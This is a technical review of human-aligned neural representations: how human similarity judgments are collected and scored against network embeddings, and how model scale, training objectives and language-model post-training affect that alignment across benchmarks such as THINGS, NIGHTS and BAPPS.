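# Human-aligned neural representations: scaling, persistence under further training, and capability cost

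## What human alignment of a representation means and how it is measured

A neural network converts each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers on the way to its output. This list is the input's *representation*, or *embedding*, and researchers usually read it from one of the network's last layers. Some pairs of inputs get more similar lists than others, so the representations implicitly rank pairs by similarity. *Human alignment* is the degree to which the similarities between a network's representations match human similarity judgments.

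*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. The systems can be two people, a monkey's brain and a human one, or two neural networks. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have worked on the question, often without reading each other's work. In human alignment, one system is a neural network and the other is people, whose representations researchers study by asking them which things look similar.

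### Vectors, angles and backbones

A representation is a vector, which means that it marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. ViT-B, a common mid-sized image network, uses 768. The individual dimensions seldom have a meaning anyone can name, but a toy version with two that do is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the first axis stand for animacy and the second for green texture, and take three images:

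- cat: (1, 0)
- lizard: (0.6, 0.8)
- fern: (0, 1)

The usual measure of similarity between two such vectors is *cosine similarity*, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates divided by the product of their lengths: cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. All three vectors here have length 1, so the denominator is 1. The similarity is 0.6 for cat and lizard, 0.8 for lizard and fern, and 0 for cat and fern, so this network represents the lizard as more similar to the fern than to the cat.

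The coordinates are made up, but the mistake does occur in practice. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that an ordinary image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the photographs shared texture, color or background.

Networks learn their representations during training, which adjusts millions of internal weights to improve the outputs on some task. *Pretraining* is the first and longest round, on a large general collection of data. An image network may learn to name the category of each photograph, often using ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It may instead learn to match photographs with their captions. *Self-supervised* learning needs no labels; for example, the network may learn to give two altered copies of the same picture similar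 vectors. Developers then reuse the pretrained network as a *backbone* for other tasks. They can freeze its weights and train something small on top, or they can continue training the weights on a narrower task, which is called *fine-tuning*. The simplest small addition is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on the frozen representations. Its accuracy indicates which information is easy to read out from those representations.

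### Why a designer might want it

Training on a task leaves much of a network's representation undetermined. Training penalizes a classifier with 1,000 labels for calling a lizard a fern, but not for placing the lizard category next to the fern category, as long as it can still separate the two. Many arrangements therefore fit the data equally well, and something other than the data must determine which one the network learns. A built-in preference among such solutions is called an *inductive bias*, and human similarity judgments are one possible source of it.

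According to Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, the gap is widest for broad categories. The networks they studied had mostly learned *local structure*, meaning which items are nearest neighbors, such as two dog breeds. They had learned much less of the *global structure*, the arrangement of broad categories, in which dogs and fish belong together as animals although they look very different. Suppose a system's only labeled example of "animal" is the photograph of the lizard, and it labels new images by their closeness to that photograph. With the vectors above, the fern is closer to the lizard than the cat is, so the system would label the fern an animal more readily than the cat. A more human arrangement would avoid that error without extra labels.

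This argument for alignment may not hold. Human judgments vary between individuals and cultures and contain contradictions, and the same paper acknowledges that a perfect match with them may not be desirable in a technical system. The benefit also may not grow steadily with alignment. The 2023 survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues describes an experiment by Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths that found a U-shaped relation between alignment and the ability to learn from few examples. Models that were highly aligned or highly misaligned with people learned well, and those in the middle did worse.

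Representational alignment is distinct from "alignment" in AI safety, which usually refers to whether a system's goals and conduct are what people want. A system can have one without the other. For example, a surveillance system could sort faces and objects exactly as its victims would, and a spam filter could serve its owner perfectly while grouping words in ways that no reader would recognize. The survey therefore treats value alignment under its own heading and warns that closer representations do not always bring more aligned behavior. The two may be indirectly connected, since a robot told to keep clear of animals will fail if it classifies lizards as plants. But that failure comes from a bad category rather than a bad goal, and a high score on any of the tests below is no evidence about goals.

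### Asking people what is similar

The obvious way to collect similarity judgments is to show people two images and ask for a rating, say from 0 to 10. This works for small sets. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, point out that *n* items make (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs, so 100 images need 4,950 ratings, and a person's sense of what a 7 means may drift along the way. Different people also use the scale differently.

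In the *odd-one-out task*, a participant sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two, instead of rating similarity on a scale. The choice implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. The third image also provides context, which can change how similar the other two seem. Kriegeskorte and Mur note, for example, that a cat and a dog can seem more alike when shown with a bird. With a broad enough set of third images, the influence of any particular context averages out.

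Kriegeskorte and Mur proposed *multi-arrangement*, in which participants drag pictures around a circular area on a computer screen so that distance reflects dissimilarity. The method is fast because each placement conveys a judgment about many pairs at once. But a flat screen has only two dimensions, and items judged similar end up so close together that their exact distances mostly reflect hand tremor. Participants therefore arrange further subsets of the pictures, spreading each subset over the full area. An algorithm picks these subsets to bring together items that were placed close to each other. A statistical procedure then merges all the arrangements into one table of dissimilarities.

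For finer visual differences, researchers mostly use a *two-alternative* judgment, in which people see a reference image and two variations of it and choose the variation closer to the reference. But people can decide for themselves what "closer" means. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The researchers also checked their data with a second test that leaves less to interpretation. Participants saw two image patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. This question has a right answer, and pairs that people confuse more often are more similar.

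### From judgments to a score

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compute a network's odd one out from the cosine similarities between its representations of three images. The two most similar images form a pair, and the remaining image counts as the network's choice. *Odd-one-out accuracy* is the share of triplets where that choice matches the human one. Random guessing gives one third. In the example, the lizard and fern have the highest cosine similarity, 0.8, so the network's odd one out is the cat. People would pair the lizard with the cat and choose the fern as the odd one out, so the triplet counts as a miss.

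Accuracy records only that the network missed, not by how much. The same study therefore also turns the three similarities into probabilities with a *softmax*, a formula that makes any set of numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1. For a triplet {i, j, k}, the probability that a pair {a, b} from it is the most similar one is

p(a, b) = exp(S(a, b)) / Z

where S is the similarity of a pair, and Z adds up the exponentials of S for all three pairs in the triplet. For the example the three exponentials are exp(0.6) = 1.82, exp(0.8) = 2.23 and exp(0) = 1, and they sum to 5.05. The human answer, cat with lizard, gets 36%. Lizard with fern gets 44%, and cat with fern 20%. So the network is wrong but not by far, and a training procedure can now push the 36% upward in small steps. In this case it would not have to push hard. Halving every value on the green-texture axis, which is a very simple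 linear transform, raises the cosine of cat and lizard to 0.83 and lowers that of lizard and fern to 0.55.

Dividing all similarities by a *temperature* before taking the exponentials makes the softmax probabilities sharper or flatter without changing their order. At a temperature of 0.1, the same three cosines give 12%, 88% and almost nothing. The temperature therefore affects how closely a model's uncertainty resembles human uncertainty, but not its odd-one-out accuracy.

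Arrangements and ratings produce a full table of pairwise similarities, and the standard tool for comparing such tables is *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that RSA describes each system's representation by a table of the distances among its responses to a set of stimuli, and then compares the two tables. Because RSA doesn't compare the response vectors directly, it can compare a network of 768 dimensions with a person dragging icons on a screen.

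Human-alignment work usually compares the two tables with a Spearman correlation, which depends only on how each table ranks the pairs. Suppose people rank cat and lizard as the most similar pair, lizard and fern second, and cat and fern last. The example network swaps the first two pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.5, whereas its odd-one-out accuracy on the same three images was zero. Real studies use far more pairs (118 images make 6,903), but RSA still measures agreement across the whole ordering, while odd-one-out accuracy depends only on which pair in each set of three images is most similar.

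Both scores need a reference point because people disagree. The odd one out is obvious among cat, dog and candelabra, but not among knife, table and candelabra. A model that gives one answer per triplet cannot match everybody, so it gets the best possible score, called the *noise ceiling*, by always giving the most popular answer. For THINGS, the largest collection of odd-one-out choices, the estimated ceiling is 67.22%, give or take about a point, based on 1,000 triplets that were each shown to 25 people. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing, which scores 33%, and the ceiling.

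The ceiling is an estimate, and it varies slightly between papers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 68.91% for the original sample and 68.74% and 67.67% for two new ones, while the 2025 study by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues uses 66.67%. Claims that a model is within a point of the ceiling therefore deserve little weight. When Hebart and colleagues had people answer the same triplet twice, agreement rose to 86.34%, though memory may have helped, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. Still, much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between people rather than careless answers, so the 67% ceiling applies to predicting people in general, and a model of one particular person could do better.

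### Four datasets, four kinds of similarity

**THINGS** covers 1,854 objects that English speakers can name and photograph, with one image for each in the similarity task. The first release held 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from 5,301 online workers, and the current one has 4.70 million from 12,340 people. This is still a small sample of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. The objects are everyday things such as dogs, cars and spaghetti, which *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes as falling into 27 broader categories. Because the makers drew triplets at random, most triplets mix objects from different categories, and the answers mainly reflect global structure. The answers also reflect perceptual properties. When Hebart and colleagues fitted a model to the choices, its 66 dimensions included "colorful" and "green" alongside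 "animal-related".

The 2025 study collected **Levels** because random triplets reveal little about finer distinctions. It used ImageNet photographs and 473 participants, and showed every triplet to five people. Coarse triplets contain images from three different categories (ceiling 61.92%), fine triplets contain three images from the same category (65.92%), and class-boundary triplets contain two images from one category and one from another (89.21%). People agree much more readily on the odd one out when the images show two dogs and a bird than when they show three unrelated things.

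The ceiling in Levels is also defined differently from the one in THINGS. It is the average rate at which one participant agreed with the majority of the other four, whereas a model's score is its agreement with the majority itself. An individual is noisier than a majority, so a good model can score above this ceiling, but that doesn't make it more humanlike than people are.

The **NIGHTS** dataset tests similarity in appearance rather than category. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 100,000 triplets, each from a single prompt naming a category. The three images in a triplet therefore show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, perspective, color, shape or the number of objects. Participants made two-alternative judgments over ten rounds, and a triplet was kept only as long as every vote agreed. Each of the 20,019 triplets in the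 final set has at least six votes, all unanimous. This selection gives very clean data, but by design it removes four fifths of the generated triplets and leaves only the mid-level similarity judgments on which people agree.

**BAPPS** tests even lower-level similarity. Zhang and colleagues took patches of 64 by 64 pixels, distorted each in two ways, and asked people which version was closer to the original. The distortions include noise, blur, small shifts, compression, and the typical flaws of image-processing networks. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) counts six families of distortion, all low-level. The patches are deliberately small, so they rarely show enough of an object for its meaning to influence the answer.

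| Dataset | Task | Random guessing | Agreement among people | What it mostly captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | Odd one out of three objects | 33.3% | Ceiling near 67% | Broad categories |
| Levels | Odd one out, at three levels of abstraction | 33.3% | 61.92% (coarse), 65.92% (fine), 89.21% (class boundary) | Global and local structure, scored separately |
| NIGHTS | Which of two variations is closer | 50% | Unanimous, by selection | Pose, layout, color, object count |
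| BAPPS | Which of two damaged patches is closer | 50% | Two to five votes each, no filter for agreement | Noise, blur and other low-level damage |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, so calling a network "human-aligned" is incomplete without naming the test. A network that scores 90% on NIGHTS and 50% on THINGS may look much more human on NIGHTS, but guessing already scores 50% there, and NIGHTS leaves out every contested triplet and measures something different. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues also observe that the middle layers of small networks best match judgments of damaged images, while the final layers best match odd-one-out choices between objects.

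### Scale, addition, persistence and cost

These measures let us ask four practical questions. The first is whether scale alone produces human alignment. If larger networks and datasets close the gap to the ceiling, no other intervention is needed.

If scale falls short, developers can try to add alignment through *human-alignment regularization*, which is any training term or step that pulls representations toward the similarity structure in human judgments. A light form is a *post-hoc transform*, a map fitted on top of a frozen backbone, like the halved axis in the example. Another form, *perceptual fine-tuning*, updates the backbone's weights using human similarity judgments.

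*Persistence* is the part of the alignment gain that remains after further training. Developers rarely stop training after one step, and later training on another task may not preserve the lizard's new position.

The *capability cost*, or alignment tax, is the performance, compute or data that developers give up to get a more human-aligned model. It could be negative if the human arrangement is as useful an inductive bias as its advocates expect.

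## Whether larger vision models become more human-aligned

"Scale" covers three quantities: parameters (the adjustable weights in a network), data (the number and variety of training images), and compute (the total arithmetic used in training, which grows with the other two). Larger networks are usually also trained on more images with a newer recipe, so a ranking of published models can't show which of these made the difference. In vision models, the three quantities have had different effects on human alignment, and those effects also depend on the test used to measure it.

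### The 2022 comparison

The claim that scale alone does little comes from the 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which scored more than 70 pretrained networks on the THINGS triplets without fitting anything to human data. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012. ViT-G/14, among the newest, is a very large *vision transformer*, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them jointly. Google trained it on JFT-3B, a private collection of about three billion images in roughly 30,000 classes. The study also included image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP, trained on captioned photographs.

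Across all these networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was 0.099, so classification accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in alignment. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly and agrees with people on 50.5% of triplets. After a decade of progress in classification, ViT-G/14 reaches 89.0% and 53.9%, which closes about a fifth of the gap between AlexNet's agreement with people and the noise ceiling of 67%. Some much newer networks agreed with people less often than AlexNet did, including the largest CLIP vision transformer, at 46.7%.

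Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were hardly any better at finding the odd one out that people pick, and a control task showed that the triplet format was not the cause. The researchers built this task from CIFAR-100, a set of small images whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader ones. Each triplet had two images from one broad class and one from another, so the labels determined the right answer. Better classifiers did better on this task, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy on it and ImageNet accuracy.

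To see what does matter, the researchers compared networks that differ in as few respects as possible. These are some of the scores:

| What varies | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | ResNet-50, cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| | ResNet-50, standard softmax | 76.9% | 50.9% |
| | ResNet-50, logit penalty | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| | ResNet-50, label smoothing | 77.6% | 45.8% |
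| Architecture | Inception-V1 | 73.6% | 50.4% |
| | ResNet-101 | 78.6% | 50.9% |
| | NASNet-L | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Size and data | ViT-S/32 (small), ImageNet | 72.2% | 40.3% |
| | ViT-B/32 (medium), ImageNet | 72.1% | 37.5% |
| | ViT-S/32 (small), ImageNet-21K | 72.9% | 46.2% |
| | ViT-B/32 (medium), ImageNet-21K | 79.2% | 44.7% |

The first four rows are the same 50-layer network trained with different loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes. Their ImageNet accuracies are within a point of each other, but their alignment differs by seven points. The next three rows use one objective with three architectures, and their ImageNet accuracy varies by seven points while their alignment varies by little more than one. Among the vision transformers, the medium network is less aligned than the small one, whether they are trained on ImageNet or ImageNet-21K. Training on ImageNet-21K, which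 has about ten times as many images and some 21,000 categories, raises alignment by six or seven points.

The training objective also mattered among self-supervised networks. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 scored 47.3% and 47.9%. Both use *contrastive* training, which pulls two altered copies of an image together and pushes other images away. SwAV and Barlow Twins, which don't push other images away, scored about 42%, although both do better on ImageNet. The conclusions about objective, data, architecture and size also held on two sets of multi-arrangement judgments.

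Training on a huge and varied dataset does not guarantee high alignment, as CLIP's raw scores show. Such datasets gave a consistent advantage only after the researchers fitted a linear transform to human judgments. Even then, every image-text and JFT model scored between 60% and 61.5%, although the image-text datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. A sixteenfold increase in data therefore improved alignment by at most 1.5 percentage points, and Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data was unlikely to close the remaining gap.

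Results also vary by concept. On triplets that depend on vehicles, ResNets with the cosine softmax did best and image-text models were among the worst. On one group of animal triplets, image-text models did well and ImageNet models came last. An average score can therefore stay flat while a model improves on some concepts and gets worse on others.

### Why scale need not help

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that the usual classification and contrastive training objectives barely constrain how a model arranges distant categories.

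Suppose a trained classifier puts each of its 1,000 classes in its own tight cluster. Swapping the tabby cat and teapot clusters, along with their output-layer weights, changes neither the predictions nor the loss, even if tabby cats are now near kettles. The same is true of any other rearrangement of the clusters, so the labels alone cannot favor the human arrangement.

Contrastive training has a similar blind spot. For a matching pair with similarity s⁺ and other items with similarities s₁, s₂ and so on, a common form of the loss is

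loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

where τ is the temperature. Take τ = 0.1, a matching pair at 0.9, and a single other item. If that item has a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes it away. At a similarity of 0.1 the loss is only 0.0003, and moving the item further off, to −0.3, saves less than that. Once the lizard is well clear of both the cat and the fern, the loss hardly changes if it drifts toward one or the other.

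Networks still learn some global structure, which is why they score around 50% on THINGS rather than the 33% expected by chance. The 2023 paper attributes this structure to the visual resemblance between related classes and to the networks' inductive biases. A larger network can satisfy the same objective more fully, but the objective does not favor a more human-like structure.

Some training objectives reduce human alignment. For a photograph of a fox, an ordinary classifier tends to give "wolf" a higher score than "teapot". Label smoothing penalizes that difference because it trains the network to spread a little probability evenly over all the wrong answers. This is probably why it lowered ResNet-50's alignment by five points without reducing its ImageNet accuracy.

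### Training on very coarse labels

If the training objective is what limits alignment, training on broad categories should raise alignment even in a small network. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* by changing only the training labels.

In one study, researchers took a pretrained network's representations of all the ImageNet training images and found their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. They split the images at the median along that direction to make two classes. Adding a split along the next direction made four classes, a third split made eight, and so on up to 64. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict only these labels. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the same images with the usual 1,000 categories.

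Mehta and Bonner scored the networks with RSA against a 66-dimensional model of the THINGS choices. A small AlexNet-style network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP beat its 1,000-class counterpart. It also beat every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, a recent self-supervised family from Meta. The eight-class network was closer to people on 82% of the 1,854 concepts, and ahead on average in all ten broader groups they examined. Coarse labels also matched or beat 1,000-way training in ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer. Coarse-trained networks that saw only 10,000 images, about 1% of the training set, still outscored the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

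The 1% figure makes the method look better than it is, because the labels came from CLIP, which had already learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Mehta and Bonner therefore also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model sorted the ImageNet categories into these classes by name, and the researchers checked the result. Networks trained on these labels scored lower on THINGS than those trained on CLIP-derived labels, but higher than those trained on 1,000 classes. Coarse labels are not sufficient on their own, since classes derived from raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, gave weak agreement with brain responses.

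This is good evidence that ordinary objectives leave human-like global structure unlearned, since labels from only eight classes, or three bits per image, supplied much of it. It doesn't show that coarse labels make a better vision system, because THINGS judgments mostly reflect the same broad categories that the labels teach. Training on eight classes does little to help a network tell a spaniel from a terrier. Mehta and Bonner accept that such fine distinctions need further learning, and they suggest training on coarse labels first and fine ones later.

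### Tests that give other answers

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, ran the most careful study of scale and found that it improves alignment on one kind of test. They trained more than 600 networks themselves and varied architecture, size and number of images separately, which removes most of the confounding that comes with downloaded models. The smallest training sets had one image per category.

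Their behavioral test used object recognition. Each network identified the objects in 240 images, and the researchers correlated its pattern of confusions with that of primate observers. Alignment kept rising with compute along the curve

S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

where S is the score, 1 is perfect, and C is training compute in units of 10¹³ operations. The exponent is small, so progress is slow. On this curve, halving the remaining misalignment takes roughly 100,000 times as much compute.

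Gokce and Schrimpf also tested how well each network's internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in four visual areas of the monkey brain. That score leveled off at 0.48. Adding images improved alignment more than adding parameters did. With ten times as much compute, the most efficient way to improve alignment is to use about five times as many images and only twice as many parameters. Contrastive training with SimCLR produced the same difference between behavioral and neural alignment. They caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they trained.

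Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report declines on three benchmarks. The first, from the public leaderboard Brain-Score, measures how well models predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the monkey brain's main area for recognizing objects. The best models' predictions improved until the models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then worsened as accuracy rose further.

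The second benchmark uses recordings from monkeys that looked at different places within the same image. The researchers tested hundreds of networks from one public library, 111 of which matched human accuracy on ImageNet. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, which dates from 2019.

People playing an online game marked the parts of a photograph that identify the object, and researchers compared the marked parts with the regions that drive each network's decision. Agreement was highest for a ResNet-50 variant made robust to adversarial images and fell steeply among more accurate models.

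These declines come with higher accuracy, which is related to size but is not the same thing. Linsley and colleagues found that, among the more accurate networks, neither the number of parameters nor the training data nor the architecture explained which ones predicted the neurons better. The results therefore count against the idea that better classifiers are automatically more brain-like, but they don't show that adding parameters causes the declines.

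Size itself seems to make vision models less aligned with human judgments of image distortion. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, studied a large public collection of vision transformers whose makers had systematically varied size, data and training length. The human data were ratings from TID2013, in which 25 photographs each appear with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The researchers measured the distance between each model's representations of the original and distorted photographs, then correlated these distances with how different the pairs looked to people.

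Larger networks matched the ratings less well at every dataset size. Repeated training on the same images lowered the match further, most of all in the largest networks. Stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) also lowered it. Increasing the number of distinct images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images processed stayed the same.

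### The newest and largest backbones

Work from 2026 extends the comparison to more recent models, though rarely with similarity judgments. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) fed the output of frozen backbones to small sequence-processing networks and compared the networks' behavior with people's. One set of backbones ran from ConvNeXt Tiny to XLarge, all with the same data, recipe and image resolution. The other ran from the Base to the Enormous version of EVA02-CLIP. Agreement with people did not rise with size in either set, and backbone family mattered more than size.

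*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares how strongly models respond to unnatural changes in a picture with how unnatural people find those changes. Among 25 image generators, larger ones tended to match human judgments better, while larger encoders (backbones that only represent images) did not reliably do so. The link between generator size and alignment was modest for faces with inverted features and absent for altered reflections. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the missing link for reflections, since different groups of participants agreed closely about them.

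The largest range of model sizes comes from neuroscience. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) describes DINOv3 networks with 21 million to 7 billion parameters, five of them trained on the same 1.7 billion images. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that DINOv3 models become more brain-like as they get larger, especially when compared with the prefrontal cortex. The plateau that Gokce and Schrimpf found in monkey visual areas may therefore not apply to other brain regions, or to networks trained on a thousand times more images than ImageNet contains.

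In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reduced the similarity structure of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions each and measured how often each dimension recurs in the other models. Models whose dimensions recurred more often also better predicted people's similarity judgments in THINGS (r = 0.76). Recurrence was almost uncorrelated with parameter count (r = 0.08) and ImageNet accuracy (r = −0.04), and it was no higher in ImageNet-21K models than in ImageNet models. The study did not report whether model size is directly linked to THINGS accuracy, and these correlations do not rule out such a link. They do suggest that making models larger does not give them more of the shared structure behind much of their agreement with people.

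*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), however, finds that larger models generally matched human similarity ratings of rocks better, with notable exceptions. Multimodal chat models did best, followed by CLIP encoders and then plain classifiers, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of training with language.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the measure

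Sorting the findings by test removes much of the apparent conflict:

| What the test compares | Effect of scale |
|---|---|
| Which objects people judge similar (THINGS) | No consistent gain from parameters; broader data helps, then levels off (Muttenthaler and colleagues) |
| Which objects primates confuse | Slow, steady gain (Gokce and Schrimpf) |
| Responses of neurons in monkey visual areas | Plateau (Gokce and Schrimpf); decline among the most accurate models (Linsley and colleagues) |
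| Which parts of an image people use to identify an object | Decline among the most accurate models (Linsley and colleagues) |
| How different a damaged image looks | Decline with size and repeated training (Hernández-Cámara and colleagues) |

People usually recognize objects correctly, so as a network becomes more accurate, it will make fewer errors that people don't make, and its confusions should become more human. Gokce and Schrimpf found that behavioral alignment closely followed accuracy. Alignment with human similarity judgments does not follow accuracy in this way, because no training label indicates whether a lizard is more like a cat or a fern. The CIFAR-100 control shows this most clearly, since classification skill predicted the label-based answers well but the human answers hardly at all.

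Even the gain in human alignment from higher accuracy is weaker when errors are scored more strictly. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, had 45 models name objects from their silhouettes and measured whether the models failed on the same images as people, after correcting for how often each was right. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four, all commercial multimodal models, were as consistent with people as people were with each other.

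Ratings of damaged images show the opposite trend, probably because training rewards a classifier for giving a blurred dog and a sharp dog the same label, which means ignoring the differences that participants are rating. Data augmentation strengthens that pressure, which fits the finding that it lowers alignment on TID2013.

In 2026, Athreya and Malladi tested a single set of models on four tasks and found that the models' rankings changed considerably between tasks, with rank correlations of only 0.15 to 0.62. Among the encoders, DINOv2 was the best at judging color similarity but average on THINGS triplets, while CLIP was the best on THINGS and unremarkable on color. Some of the tasks had only 40 items, so noise accounts for part of the change in rankings.

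*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision transformers, including DINOv3 and SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP. The models were generally less aligned with humans on broad categories, measured with THINGS, than on fine visual detail, measured with NIGHTS. Models with higher THINGS alignment tended to have internal features that people could understand more easily (correlation 0.84), but this was not true of NIGHTS alignment (−0.41). Six models are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern suggests that recently pretrained models have the most room for improvement in global structure.

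The choice of measure does not fully explain why studies disagree about whether larger models are more human-aligned. Studies that compare models with brain responses also disagree, and they differ in the range of model sizes, the training data and the brain region all at once.

For networks trained to classify images, adding parameters has not reliably improved agreement with people about which kinds of object are similar. Broader training data has improved it up to a point, and the choice of training objective has mattered more than size. But scale has made models more human-like in which objects they confuse, and it has made image generators more human-like, so the general claim that scale does not make vision models more human is wrong.

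Even the narrower claim does not rule out a slow gain, because none of these studies varied model size and data in a controlled way and tested the results on THINGS. If similarity judgments followed the same curve as object confusions, a tenfold increase in compute would remove about 13% of the remaining gap, or roughly two points for a network that starts at 50%. An effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in the 2022 comparison, because changing the loss function alone shifted ResNet-50's score by seven points.

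## Size and post-training in language models

A language model learns to predict text, which contains information about how people judge similarity that an image classifier's labels lack. For example, people write about both lizards and cats eating, sleeping and running away, and a model has to learn some of this overlap to predict text well. Larger language models predict text better, so size could bring their similarity judgments closer to people's, even though it has done little for vision models.

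Language models also go through *post-training*. A *base model* has only had pretraining and continues whatever text it is given. Developers turn it into an assistant by *instruction tuning*, which trains it on requests paired with good answers. Many add *reasoning training*, which rewards correct solutions reached by writing out intermediate steps. Either kind of training could change which things the model represents as similar, though neither is designed to make those similarities more human-like.

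### Asking models which concepts are similar

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters on 128 object concepts from THINGS. Each prompt named three concepts, without pictures, and asked which of two was more similar to the third, such as whether a lion is more like a bear or a banjo. Every model answered 35,000 of these questions.

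An algorithm turned each model's answers into a map of 128 points in 30 dimensions, with concepts close together if the model had often called them similar. The human map came from the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices in THINGS. The orientation and scale of such a map are arbitrary, just as two maps of the same cities can agree even if one is upside down. The researchers therefore used *Procrustes alignment*, which rotates, rescales and shifts the model's map until it lies as close as possible to the human one. The score is

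R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (squared spread of the human points)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the model's map explains none of the human arrangement. The best model, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B from Alibaba, scored 0.492. These are some of the pairs for which the study tested both versions:

| Model | Parameters | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
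| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 0.299 | 0.414 |

Across all the models, alignment correlated with parameter count at 0.45. In a regression that included all the design choices and allowed for differences between model families, instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.13. Layer width and context length had coefficients between 0.04 and 0.05. Parameter count no longer explained anything that the other factors didn't. The same was true of attention-head dimensionality, although the paper's abstract lists it among the strongest predictors.

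Both results about size can be true, because larger models also usually have wider layers, accept longer texts and have trained on more data. A simple correlation includes the effects of these other factors, while the regression in effect compares models that match on them. In Gemma 3, for example, going from 270 million to 4 billion parameters raises the tuned model's score fivefold, but going from 4 to 27 billion adds only 0.02.

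The regression doesn't show that scaling up is useless for alignment, however. A model's parameter count depends mostly on the width and number of its layers, so with width held fixed, the regression mainly tests whether extra layers help. Larger models are normally wider too, and the added width may improve alignment.

### Did tuning change the concepts or only the answers?

Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's. But tuning may mostly teach a model to answer the question, which would also fit their data. A base model may continue the prompt with another question, or pick whichever concept came first, and the map built from its answers will then be poor even if its internal arrangement of concepts is good.

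The scores of Qwen2.5-7B make it plausible that low alignment before instruction tuning reflects trouble following the task's instructions. A model with 7 billion parameters probably knows something about how a lion compares with a banjo before it learns to follow instructions. Among the language models, alignment also correlated at 0.68 with scores on an instruction-following benchmark. The researchers also scored FastText, a much smaller and older system that assigns every word one fixed vector. It can't follow instructions, so they used its vectors directly. Its alignment was notably high, so ordinary text statistics carry much of the structure that alignment measures.

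Some developers release a model at several stages of post-training, which helps show where the gain comes from. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, first learns to answer requests from sample answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally undergoes reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. The 13-billion-parameter version rose from 0.299 to 0.392, 0.406 and 0.414, with most of the gain at the first stage. The 7-billion version rose from 0.179 to 0.347 and 0.357, then fell to 0.241 after reinforcement learning, losing about two thirds of its gain. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show that post-training can lower alignment as well as raise it.

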